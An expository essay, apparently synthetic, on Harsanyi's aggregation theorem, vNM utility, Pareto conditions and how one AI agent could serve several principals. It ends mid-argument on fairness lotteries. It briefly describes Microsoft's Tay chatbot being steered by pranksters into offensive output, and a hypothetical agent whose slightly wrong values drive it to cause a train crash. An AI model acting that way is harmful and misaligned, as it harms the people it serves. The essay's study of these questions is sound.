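# Serving several principals at once: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the alignment of one agent to many utility functions

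## What does it mean for an agent to have its principal's utility function?

An agent is a person or system that chooses actions on behalf of a principal, which may be a person, company or state. For example, a lawyer is an agent for a client, and a manager is an agent for shareholders. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when an agent's aims or information differ from the principal's, and artificial intelligence researchers have adopted their terms, with the AI system as the agent. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the word "agent" to robots, corporations and web-based AI systems, since each follows a policy, which is a rule that fixes its action after every possible history of observations and actions.

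In decision theory, an agent is aligned with a principal exactly when the two have the same utility function. This definition works well for a single principal, but many agents serve several, who often want different things. A trustee, for example, may act for several heirs, and a joint venture for several firms. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem, originally about moral judgements of a whole society, which implies that an agent that respects its principals' unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell later worked out what changes when the principals also hold different beliefs.

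### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is one way things might turn out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the outcomes are holidays, and a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Any three numbers represent this ranking as long as Cardiff gets the highest and Amsterdam the lowest. Such numbers are not enough for choices that involve risk, because changing them while keeping their order can reverse which option has the higher average. For example, an even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. If the 5 is changed to 10, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the second average rises to 5 and is now the higher one.

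The remedy is to ask about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller finds that lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

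The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when a person's preferences allow this kind of measurement. Their theorem (vNM for short) needs four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
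- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third lottery into each of two others does not change which of the two the person prefers.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function from outcomes to numbers such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of that function. This function is the person's vNM utility. It summarizes a pattern of preference and need not measure pleasure or any other mental state. Likewise, saying that an artificial agent "prefers" one lottery to another need only mean that its choices follow such an ordering.

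Many people violate the independence axiom when choosing between pairs of lotteries that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, and they do not seem irrational for it. Even so, the results on several principals mostly assume that each principal has a utility function.

### Why "the same function" allows a different scale

The traveller's preferences don't require us to assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must move to 4 to stay three quarters of the way between them. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the new scale ranks all lotteries in the same order as the old one. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of a degree, but not which of two days is warmer.

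Generally, a positive multiple and a constant make no difference. If U' = a·U + b, then the expected value of U' is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so whichever lottery scored higher before still does. The multiplier a must be positive, since a negative one would turn the ranking upside down. The converse also holds, and it is the part of the vNM theorem that matters most here: two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in this way. So an agent has its principal's utility function when

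U_agent = a·U_principal + b, with a > 0.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) base their measure of alignment in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* on this relation, called utility equivalence. They rescale both functions by subtracting a constant and dividing by a measure of size, then use the distance between them to give a score from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. They distinguish alignment from capability. Utility equivalence rules out a self-driving car taking the motorway because it ranks routes differently from a passenger who prefers the seafront, but a car that shares the passenger's ranking may still choose a bad route because it cannot work out the best one.

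The free choice of scale becomes a problem when we want to add up different people's utilities. Two travellers can have identical numbers for the three cities even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, vNM utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that Cardiff is worth more to one person than to another.

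An agent can rank all sure outcomes as its principal does and still not have an equivalent utility function. Suppose the traveller assigns utilities of 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, while the agent assigns 0, 0.25 and 1. Both rank the cities in the same order. But if the agent is offered either Bangkok for certain or a fair coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, it takes the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 on both scales. The traveller would have preferred Bangkok.

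An agent can be unsafe even if its utility function is equivalent to its principal's in nearly every state. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in charge of two switches at a railway junction. The humans give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states in which one train makes a needless turn, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. The agent gives the first three states the same values but gives the crash 1. If it optimizes hard enough for those values, it will cause the crash. The paper proves a general version for finite worlds, on a scale where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. If the humans regard no available state as perfect and are not indifferent between all of them, any test that allows the agent's value for a single state to be wrong will pass some agent whose optimization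 ends in the worst state. The proof shows that such agents exist but doesn't estimate how often training would produce one, so it is more a reason to require equivalence in every state than a reason to expect disaster.

### What one principal gets from it

When their utility functions are equivalent, the agent ranks every lottery as the principal does. From any menu, it picks either what the principal would have picked or something the principal likes equally well, so the principal loses nothing by delegating.

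That holds for lotteries, whose probabilities are given. Most decisions come without stated probabilities, so the agent's beliefs matter too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition, taken from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues, under which a principal should be willing to hand over any decision whatever to an agent that shares her utility function. She must totally trust the agent, which means that on learning that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t herself.

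Their example has two possible states of the world, which the principal thinks equally likely, and two options. The first option has utility 1 for her in the first state and −1 in the second, and the second option has the reverse, so each has an expected utility of 0. The agent assigns the true state a probability of 80% in one state and 90% in the other, so it always picks the better option, and delegation is worth 1 to her. If the agent's beliefs are swapped so that it always thinks the false state more likely, it always picks the worse option. Delegation is then worth −1, even though the agent's utility function is still exactly hers.

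Herrmann and colleagues also point out that people sensibly delegate to agents who do not share their values when the agents' competence makes up for it. For example, someone may hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Delegation on a particular matter can therefore be useful without equivalence. A principal would want equivalence from an agent that may face any decision, but even then it is only half of what she needs.

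### Adding a second principal

Two sisters, Ruth and Ines, inherit a house and hire one agent to deal with it. There are two outcomes, selling and keeping. Ruth's utility is 1 for selling and 0 for keeping, and Ines's is the reverse. Can the agent have a utility function U equivalent to both of theirs?

If U is equivalent to Ruth's utility function, then U(sell) − U(keep) = a·(1 − 0) = a for some positive a. If U is equivalent to Ines's, then U(sell) − U(keep) = c·(0 − 1) = −c for some positive c. No number is both positive and negative, so no U is equivalent to both. If the agent is indifferent between selling and keeping, the difference is zero and its ranking matches neither sister's.

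An agent can have the utility function of several principals only if those principals' functions are already equivalent. If the agent's function is equivalent to both Ruth's and Ines's, then Ruth's and Ines's are equivalent to each other. Principals can fail this condition without wanting opposite things. Two travellers might both rank Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam, but one places Bangkok at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. They agree on how to rank the sure outcomes, but their functions are not equivalent because they disagree about which risks are worth taking.

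*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn the wishes of several people at once, and states that "it is impossible to align the AI to perfectly match the preferences of everyone." The paper notes that most earlier work concerned one human and one AI system, a convenient setting because the two share a goal. It contrasts this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. A group of pranksters among the users wanted that entertainment to be offensive, and within a day they had Tay producing it.

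Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and the system learns a reward function from their choices. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most such methods assume a single underlying reward function and treat disagreement among the people comparing responses as noise. That assumption is false for the sisters Ruth and Ines, who disagree because they have different utility functions.

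*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the standard view that alignment with one principal means matching that principal's preferences, and alignment with several means satisfying their aggregate preferences. It objects even to the one-principal part, arguing that a person's preferences shift with time and context and may not capture what the person values. Someone who accepts the one-principal part still has to explain what "aggregate" means.

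*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying for whom. A system can perform almost perfectly and transparently but still be misaligned because it pursues one group's goals at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is more a matter of governance than of engineering. The sisters' case supports part of this conclusion, since no redesign of the agent will make their wishes compatible, but it doesn't show which institution should choose between them.

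### The least that principals can still ask

One agent cannot share both Ruth's and Ines's utility functions. They can still insist that it follow the Pareto principle, under which the agent must prefer one option to another whenever every principal does. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a slightly stronger version, in which an option also counts as better when it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

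The principle seems as weak as a useful requirement can be. It leaves the agent free wherever the sisters disagree, so an agent that always sides with Ruth satisfies it. An agent that violates it ranks some option above another that all of its principals prefer, and none of them has a reason to want that.

The principle is weak, but it rules out some choices once lotteries are among the options. Suppose the sisters could also rent the house out, which is worth 0.4 to each. Neither selling nor keeping is better than renting for both of them, but a fair coin toss between selling and keeping gives Ruth and Ines each an expected utility of 0.5. Both prefer the toss to renting, so the agent must prefer it too, and an agent that chooses renting as the obvious compromise violates the principle. This comparison is ex ante, meaning it is made before the coin lands. Afterwards, one sister will have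 a utility of 0 and will wish the agent had rented the house out.

Critch and Russell apply the same idea to the whole policy of an agent that acts over many steps. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's.

### What principals want and what they expect

Principals can also differ in the probabilities they use to calculate expected utility. The sisters agreed on the probabilities in their coin toss. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard treatment of choices without such agreed probabilities. In his theory, a person chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. A walk without an umbrella, for example, is comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. If the person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a utility function over outcomes,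 which represents what the person wants, and a probability function over states, which represents what the person believes. The probability function is unique, while the utility function again has an arbitrary zero and unit. A principal's prior is their probability function before the agent has observed anything.

Suppose two partners own a farm, employ one manager, and have the same utility function, which assigns one unit to each tonne harvested. Millet yields 6 tonnes in a dry year and 4 in a wet one, while maize yields 2 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one. One partner thinks the chance of a dry year is 90%, and so expects 5.8 tonnes from millet and 2.8 from maize. The other thinks it is 30%, and so expects 4.6 from millet and 7.6 from maize. Even a manager with exactly the same utility function as the partners cannot choose a crop that both would choose.

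Ruth and Ines, by contrast, could agree on every probability and still want opposite things. Principals may differ in their utilities, their priors or both, and Critch and Russell's model allows for this by giving each principal its own utility function and probabilities. They define a Pareto-optimal policy using each principal's expected utility, calculated from that principal's own beliefs.

What does the Pareto principle require of an agent that serves several principals who share a prior but have different utility functions? What does it require if their priors also differ?

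## What does Harsanyi's theorem say, and why is it true?

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that if the principals share a prior and the agent itself satisfies the vNM axioms, the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions. The theorem applies to many kinds of groups. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives as possible examples a family, the European Union acting for its member states, and an AI agent acting in the interest of a collection of humans.

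### The theorem

Number the principals from 1 to m and call their vNM utility functions u₁, …, uₘ. The agent also has a vNM utility function, u₀. All of them rank the same lotteries over the same outcomes. Harsanyi's original condition was Pareto indifference: if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. The theorem is that there are then numbers w₁, …, wₘ and a constant c such that

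u₀ = w₁·u₁ + … + wₘ·uₘ + c.

The numbers w₁, …, wₘ are the weights. Under Pareto indifference alone they can have any sign. For example, an agent that wants the exact opposite of what its only principal wants is indifferent whenever the principal is, so it meets the condition with a weight of −1. Stronger conditions restrict the signs:

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Weights |
|---|---|---|
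| Pareto indifference | It is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every principal is | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | It likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every principal does | Can all be zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | It meets the weak preference condition, and it strictly prefers the lottery if at least one principal does | Can all be positive |

De Meyer and Mongin (1995) prove the results in all three rows in *A note on affine aggregation*. Each result also holds in reverse, and the converse is easier to prove. For example, if no weight is negative, a change that lowers no principal's expected utility cannot lower the agent's.

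With a single principal, the formula becomes u₀ = w₁·u₁ + c, and strong Pareto allows w₁ to be positive. u₀ and u₁ are then equivalent utility functions, so the definition of alignment with one principal is a special case of the theorem.

The table omits the plain Pareto principle, which applies only when every principal strictly prefers the same option. By itself, it is too weak to settle the signs of the weights. Suppose Ines does not care what happens to the house. Then the sisters never both strictly prefer one option to another, so an agent that wants the opposite of whatever Ruth wants never violates the principle. Or suppose the sisters care only about whether to sell, and want opposite things, while the agent cares only about the colour of the front door. Again the principle never applies, and the agent's utility function is not a weighted sum of the sisters'. These examples follow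 abstract counterexamples by De Meyer and Mongin, who show that if all the principals strictly rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, the plain Pareto principle implies weights that are zero or positive, with at least one positive.

### An example with four outcomes

Two principals have these utilities for four outcomes:

| Outcome | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
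| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

A fair coin toss between A and B gives each principal an expected utility of 5, the same as D. Both principals are indifferent between D and the toss, so under Pareto indifference the agent must be indifferent too. Its utility for D must therefore be halfway between its utilities for A and B. For example, if it values A at 20 and B at 10, it must value D at 15.

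Peitler and Schlag (2024) use this mechanism to prove the theorem in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. In their example, every principal's utility for an outcome d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c. Every principal is then indifferent between a fair coin toss over a and b and one over c and d, so the agent's utility for d must follow the same formula. They remove outcomes like d one at a time. Once none are left, any numbers the agent might assign to the remaining outcomes can be written as a weighted sum of the principals' utilities plus a constant.

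In the table above, removing D leaves A, B and C. Pareto indifference puts no restriction on how the agent values these three, so consider an agent that assigns them 10, 10 and 5. It must then value D at 10. To find its weights, we solve three equations:

- 10·w₁ + c = 10 (from A)
- 10·w₂ + c = 10 (from B)
- 6·w₁ + 6·w₂ + c = 5 (from C)

The equations for A and B imply that the two weights are equal. Subtracting the equation for A from the one for C gives 2·w₁ = −5, so both weights are −2.5 and c is 35. This agent satisfies Pareto indifference, but it prefers the coin toss, which it values at 10, to C, which it values at 5, even though both principals prefer C. The negative weights reverse the principals' shared preference. An agent that assigns 10, 10 and 12 to A, B and C has weights of 1 and 1 and, like the principals, prefers C to the toss.

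### Why the utilities add up

These weak conditions lead the agent to add the utilities, which may seem surprising, since it could have multiplied them or looked only at the worst-off principal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the addition by comparing two coin tosses. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

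Ann has an even chance of an apple in either toss, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss, so the agent must be indifferent. Put the agent's utility at 0 for the outcome in which both get coconuts. Then

½·u₀(apple and strawberry) = ½·u₀(apple and coconut) + ½·u₀(coconut and strawberry).

Multiplying by 2 shows that the agent's utility for pleasing both is the sum of its utilities for pleasing each alone. An agent that disliked inequality might prefer the toss in which Ann and Bob always fare the same, but Pareto indifference rules out that preference.

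### The proof

With n outcomes, a utility function is a list of n numbers, one for each outcome, and a lottery is a list of n probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery p under a utility function u is u·p, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Two lists are perpendicular if this sum is zero. The symbol **1** stands for the list of n ones. Hänni adapted the following proof of the Pareto indifference case from a 1992 paper by Peter Hammond.

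Let V be the set of all lists of the form w₁·u₁ + … + wₘ·uₘ + c·**1**, with weights of any sign. V is a flat surface through the origin, such as a line or a plane. We have to show that u₀ lies in V. Dropping a perpendicular from u₀ onto V splits u₀ into v + r, where v lies in V and r is perpendicular to everything in V. If r is zero, u₀ lies in V.

Let p be the uniform lottery, which gives each of the n outcomes probability 1/n, and let q = p + ε·r for some small positive ε. Since r is perpendicular to **1**, its entries add up to zero, so the entries of q add up to 1. If ε is small enough, none of them is negative, so q is a lottery. Since r is perpendicular to each uᵢ, every principal has the same expected utility from q as from p and is indifferent between them. The agent is therefore indifferent too, which means u₀·r = 0. But u₀·r = v·r + r·r = r·r, which is the sum of the squares of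 r's entries and is zero only if every entry is zero. So r is zero, and u₀ is a weighted sum of the uᵢ plus a constant.

For the weak preference condition, we replace V with the set K of sums whose weights are all nonnegative, though c may still have any sign. K is a closed convex cone, meaning that it includes its boundary and that adding two members or multiplying one by a positive number gives another member. Suppose u₀ is outside K. Let k be the point of K nearest to u₀, and let d = k − u₀. Then the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to d separates u₀ from K, with d·u₀ < 0 and d·x ≥ 0 for every x in K. If d·x were negative for some x in K, adding a small multiple of x to k would give a point of K closer to u₀, contradicting the choice of k. Scaling k slightly up or down also gives points of K, and none can be closer to u₀ than k, so d·k = 0. Hence d·u₀ = −d·d, which is negative.

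We repeat the step from the uniform lottery p, with q = p + ε·d. Both **1** and −**1** belong to K, so d·**1** = 0 and q is a lottery for small ε. Each uᵢ belongs to K, so d·uᵢ ≥ 0 and every principal likes q at least as much as p. But d·u₀ is negative, so the agent likes q less. That contradicts the weak preference condition, so u₀ belongs to K.

Strong Pareto needs a slightly different separation, which De Meyer and Mongin carry out in terms of gains and losses. Moving from one lottery to another gives a list of m + 1 changes in expected utility: the agent's change, then each principal's. These lists and their multiples form a flat surface G through the origin. Strong Pareto implies that, apart from the list of zeros, G contains no list in which no principal loses and the agent does not gain. Let T be the set of all lists of this excluded kind whose entries, ignoring signs, add up to 1.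 T is convex, closed and bounded, and it does not touch G. So there are coefficients −a, b₁, …, bₘ such that the sum

−a·(agent's change) + b₁·(principal 1's change) + … + bₘ·(principal m's change)

is zero for every list in G and positive for every list in T. One list in T has the agent losing 1 and no other changes, so a is positive. Another has principal 1 gaining 1 and no other changes, so b₁ is positive, and likewise for the other principals. Within G, the agent's change therefore equals the sum of the principals' changes weighted by bᵢ/a, all of which are positive. Those are the weights.

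De Meyer and Mongin's proof works whenever the achievable lists of utilities, including the agent's, form a convex set. This condition holds because lotteries can be mixed, so the number of outcomes need not be finite.

### When the weights are unique

Suppose Ruth and Ines can only sell or keep the house, and the agent assigns 1 to selling and 0 to keeping. We can describe the agent as giving Ruth a weight of 1 and Ines a weight of 0. But weights of 2 and 1, with a constant of −1, produce the same utility function, and so do weights of 0 and −1, with a constant of 1. We cannot tell from the agent's preferences which description is right, because Ines's utility is always 1 minus Ruth's.

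Once we fix the scales of all the utility functions, the weights are unique exactly when the principals' functions and the constant function are linearly independent, meaning that no principal's function equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, show that this holds exactly when, for every principal, there are two lotteries such that this principal prefers one and all the others are indifferent. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, calls this condition on preferences "independent prospects".

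We can also use such pairs of lotteries to measure the weights. In the example with four outcomes, a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B gives the principals expected utilities of 6 and 4, while C gives them 6 and 6. The two options differ only for principal 2, by 2 units, so the agent's utility for C minus its expected utility for the lottery must be 2·w₂. For the agent that assigned 10, 10 and 5 to A, B and C, this difference is 5 − 10 = −5, so w₂ is again −2.5. The sisters' weights become unique if they can rent the house out for a utility of 0.4 each. Ruth is then indifferent between renting and a lottery with a 40% chance of selling and a 60% chance of keeping, while Ines prefers the lottery.

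If we double the agent's utility function, all the weights double, so only their ratios affect its choices. The ratios depend on the units in which we write the principals' utilities. The theorem also takes one set of utility functions as given, which makes the weights depend on those functions, as Mongin (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. The weights can change if a principal's wishes change, and they need not be equal, so the theorem leaves open how much each principal should count.

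### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi treated the agent's utility as a function of the list of the principals' expected utilities and tried to show that this function is linear. Coulhon and Mongin judged his 1955 argument too vague and found a mistake in his 1977 version. Part of the mistake involves multiplying a list of utilities by a negative number. In the example above, some lottery gives (10, 0) but none gives (−10, 0), so a function defined only on achievable lists has no value at (−10, 0). The step works only after moving the origin to a point inside the set of achievable lists. Hänni's proof avoids the problem by starting from the uniform lottery, where any small enough change to the probabilities that keeps their sum at 1 gives another lottery.

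The theorem itself was right. Domotor published a new proof in 1979, and Fishburn, Border and Selinger published others in the 1980s. Most early proofs also assumed that certain convenient combinations of utilities for the principals could be achieved by lotteries, but Mongin notes that this assumption is unnecessary.

Harsanyi also seems to have believed that strong Pareto would make the weights positive. Coulhon and Mongin said this was false when the principals' utility functions are not independent. Six years later, De Meyer and Mongin proved that positive weights always exist, although without independence other weights may describe the same agent equally well.

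### Pareto-optimal choices without a vNM agent

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent has vNM preferences over all lotteries. Weighted sums also appear without that assumption if we look only at which policy the agent follows. Critch and Russell call this result the Polytope Lemma and use it as the first step towards their own theorem.

Suppose the agent can choose at random between policies before it starts and then follow the chosen one to the end. If it follows one policy with probability α and another with probability 1 − α, each principal's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, weighted by α and 1 − α. So if we plot every policy as a point whose coordinates are the principals' expected utilities, every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, S.

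Let x be the point of a Pareto-optimal policy, and let P be the set of all points, achievable or not, that are strictly better than x for every principal. P is convex and has no point in common with S, since otherwise the agent could make everyone better off. A hyperplane therefore separates P from S, which means there are weights w₁, …, wₘ, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of utilities at any point of P is at least as large as at any point of S. No weight can be negative, because P contains points where the corresponding principal's utility is arbitrarily large, and a negative weight would make the sum at such points arbitrarily low. P also contains points arbitrarily close to x, so the weighted sum at x is at least as large as anywhere in S. The policy therefore maximizes that sum.

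In the example with four outcomes, the achievable points form a triangle with corners at A, B and C, and D is the midpoint of the side between A and B. If the weights add up to 1, A has the highest weighted sum when principal 1's weight is above 0.6, C when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and B when it is below 0.4. At exactly 0.6, A, C and every mixture of the two are tied. C is better than D for both principals, so D is not Pareto-optimal and never has the highest weighted sum.

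The result depends on the agent being able to choose at random between options. If Ruth and Ines's agent could not toss a coin, renting the house out would be Pareto-optimal, but no weights would favour it. One sister must have at least half of the total weight, so either selling or keeping the house would score at least 0.5, while renting would score 0.4.

The Polytope Lemma has weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's theorem and a weaker conclusion. It gives weights for an agent's choice from one set of policies, but the weights may differ when the same agent chooses from another set. In Harsanyi's theorem, the same weights determine how the agent ranks all lotteries, including those it would never choose.

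An agent that always maximizes the product of its two principals' expected utilities follows the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950, with failure to agree worth 0 to each side. From A, B, C and their mixtures, the agent picks C, where the product is 36. Suppose its options are instead mixtures of two other outcomes, one worth 10 to principal 1 and 0 to principal 2, the other worth 0 to principal 1 and 2 to principal 2. The agent then tosses a fair coin, which gives the principals expected utilities of 5 and 1. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, so each maximizes some weighted sum. But the coin toss does so only if principal 2's weight is five times principal 1's, and with those weights the agent should have picked B over C, so no single weighted sum explains both choices. Peitler and Schlag point out that Nash's solution cannot come from choosing the best option under any social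 preference that satisfies the vNM axioms.

### Weights of zero

Suppose an agent gives principal 1 a weight of 1 and principal 2 a weight of 0. It can choose A, with utilities of 10 and 0, or an outcome E, with utilities of 10 and 3. Both maximize its weighted sum, so the agent may choose A, even though E is better for principal 2 and no worse for principal 1.

Whether A counts as Pareto-optimal depends on the definition. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for every principal, and strongly Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. When E is the only alternative, A is weakly but not strongly Pareto-optimal. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) used the weak definition and correctly stated that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected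 utilities, with weights that are zero or positive. Critch and Russell kept this statement but adopted the strong definition, under which the "if" half fails for policies like the choice of A.

Requiring every weight to be positive solves this problem. If a policy maximizes a sum with only positive weights, it is strongly Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped one principal and hurt nobody would raise the sum. In Critch and Russell's model the reverse is also true. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, the achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every strongly Pareto-optimal point of a polytope maximizes some sum with only positive weights. The reverse can fail if the set of achievable points has a curved edge. For example, if the set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the point (1, 0) is strongly Pareto-optimal, but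 it maximizes the weighted sum only when principal 2's weight is zero.

### Everyone must use the same probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals and the agent all assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of each option. The proof uses the same lotteries p and q to calculate everyone's expected utility. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each principal only because both believe the coin is fair.

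Suppose principal 1 thinks the coin has a 70% chance of giving A, and principal 2 thinks it has a 70% chance of giving B. Each now expects 7 from the toss and prefers it to C, which is worth 6 to each. An agent that gives both principals a weight of 1 still chooses C, whatever it believes about the coin. If it thinks the chance of A is p, it values the toss at 10·p + 10·(1 − p) = 10 and C at 12. It therefore overrules a unanimous preference even though it is maximizing a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights. The problem is general. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, cite a series of results showing that this kind of aggregation is impossible when people choose by their own subjective probabilities, unless they all share the same beliefs.

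The Polytope Lemma survives such disagreement. Its proof plots each principal's expected utility as that principal calculates it, and requires agreement only on the probabilities with which the agent chooses between policies. For two principals, a Pareto-optimal policy still maximizes

w₁·E₁[u₁] + w₂·E₂[u₂],

where E₁ and E₂ are expected values under each principal's own beliefs. When the beliefs are the same, we can write E for both, and the sum becomes E[w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂]. The agent then maximizes the expected value of one utility function, as in Harsanyi's theorem. When the beliefs differ, that last step is no longer available.

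## Which assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem can be rejected, and at what cost?

Someone who dislikes the weighted sum can reject one of Harsanyi's premises even when all the principals agree on the probabilities. Most objections are to the vNM axioms, especially the requirement that the agent obey independence.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to all of humanity. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post argues that such an AI must add up people's utilities, since under any other rule it could make a choice that is worse for everyone.

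The post makes the same argument against an AI that also values equality. Such an AI might rent out Ruth and Ines's house rather than toss a coin to decide whether to sell it, although both sisters prefer the toss.

One commenter replied that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion need only say which premise they reject. The post assumes, for example, a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. If the AI instead counted whoever was alive at some future date, people would have a reason to create allies or kill opponents before then. Another commenter imagined six people who all want the same slice of pie. Rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fair, but an agent that satisfies the vNM axioms cannot prefer the roll to every one of its possible results.

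### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people. If the government counts them equally, it is indifferent about who gets the good, and independence then makes it indifferent between choosing either person outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

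The sisters' agent faces the same choice if Ruth and Ines also inherit a ring, which each values at 1. With equal weights, the agent assigns a score of 1 to giving the ring to Ruth, giving it to Ines, and tossing a coin for it. With unequal weights, it prefers to give the ring to the sister with the larger weight, so no weights make it strictly prefer the toss.

People sometimes insist on lotteries. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, both because everyone had equal rights and because a lottery guards against partiality. A vNM agent can accept the point about partiality, since a lottery may prevent a corrupt choice, but Diamond's objection depends on the point about equal rights.

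Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer. He also asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their genes and circumstances. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, likewise argues that fairness applies to what happens to people and that equal chances have no value in themselves. According to *Social welfare functions and fairness*, a coin toss is a procedure for choosing an allocation, and Harsanyi's mistake was to include such procedures among the options that society ranks. We can then keep the weighted sum for ranking allocations, but the agent still has to decide whether to toss the coin, and the weighted sum gives it no reason to.

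Epstein and Segal answer the point about biology with an example. Suppose surgeons can transplant organs without risk or cost, and someone's organ fails. The government could do nothing or force a randomly chosen person to swap organs with the patient. An agent that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between these policies, but few people would be. Epstein and Segal say that organ failure was already a natural lottery, so people no longer have equal claims to healthy organs and a second lottery would make things worse. Their answer works only if the agent takes past chances into account.

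### Writing unfairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to keep both independence and the preference for the toss. If Ruth is given the ring outright, Ines goes without it and is also treated unfairly. Suppose the unfairness lowers Ines's utility by 0.2. Giving Ruth the ring then yields 1 for Ruth and −0.2 for Ines, a total of 0.8, while the toss yields a total of 1 whoever wins. An agent that weights the sisters equally now strictly prefers the toss.

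But the new outcomes are hard to fit into the theorem, because the vNM axioms apply to every lottery over them. One such lottery would be a fair toss between "Ruth gets the ring and Ines had no chance" and "Ines gets the ring and Ruth had no chance", which is impossible because the toss itself gives both sisters a chance. *Fairness and risk attitudes* grants that Diamond's judgement calls for a careful description of outcomes, but points out that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

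If Ines minds the unfairness, the loss of 0.2 belongs in her utility function, and the agent should count it anyway. If neither sister cares how the agent chose, both are indifferent between getting a given result fairly and unfairly, so Pareto indifference requires the agent to be indifferent too.

### What happens after the coin lands

Suppose an agent prefers the toss, without redescribing the outcomes, and the coin lands in Ruth's favour. The agent can now give her the ring or toss again. If it still prefers a toss to an outright gift, it tosses again after every result and never hands over the ring.

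In Epstein and Segal's solution, the agent remembers the first toss. Before the toss, it ranks complete plans for what to do on heads and on tails. If the coin lands heads, it should rank its remaining options as it ranked the plans containing them, with the plan for tails held fixed.

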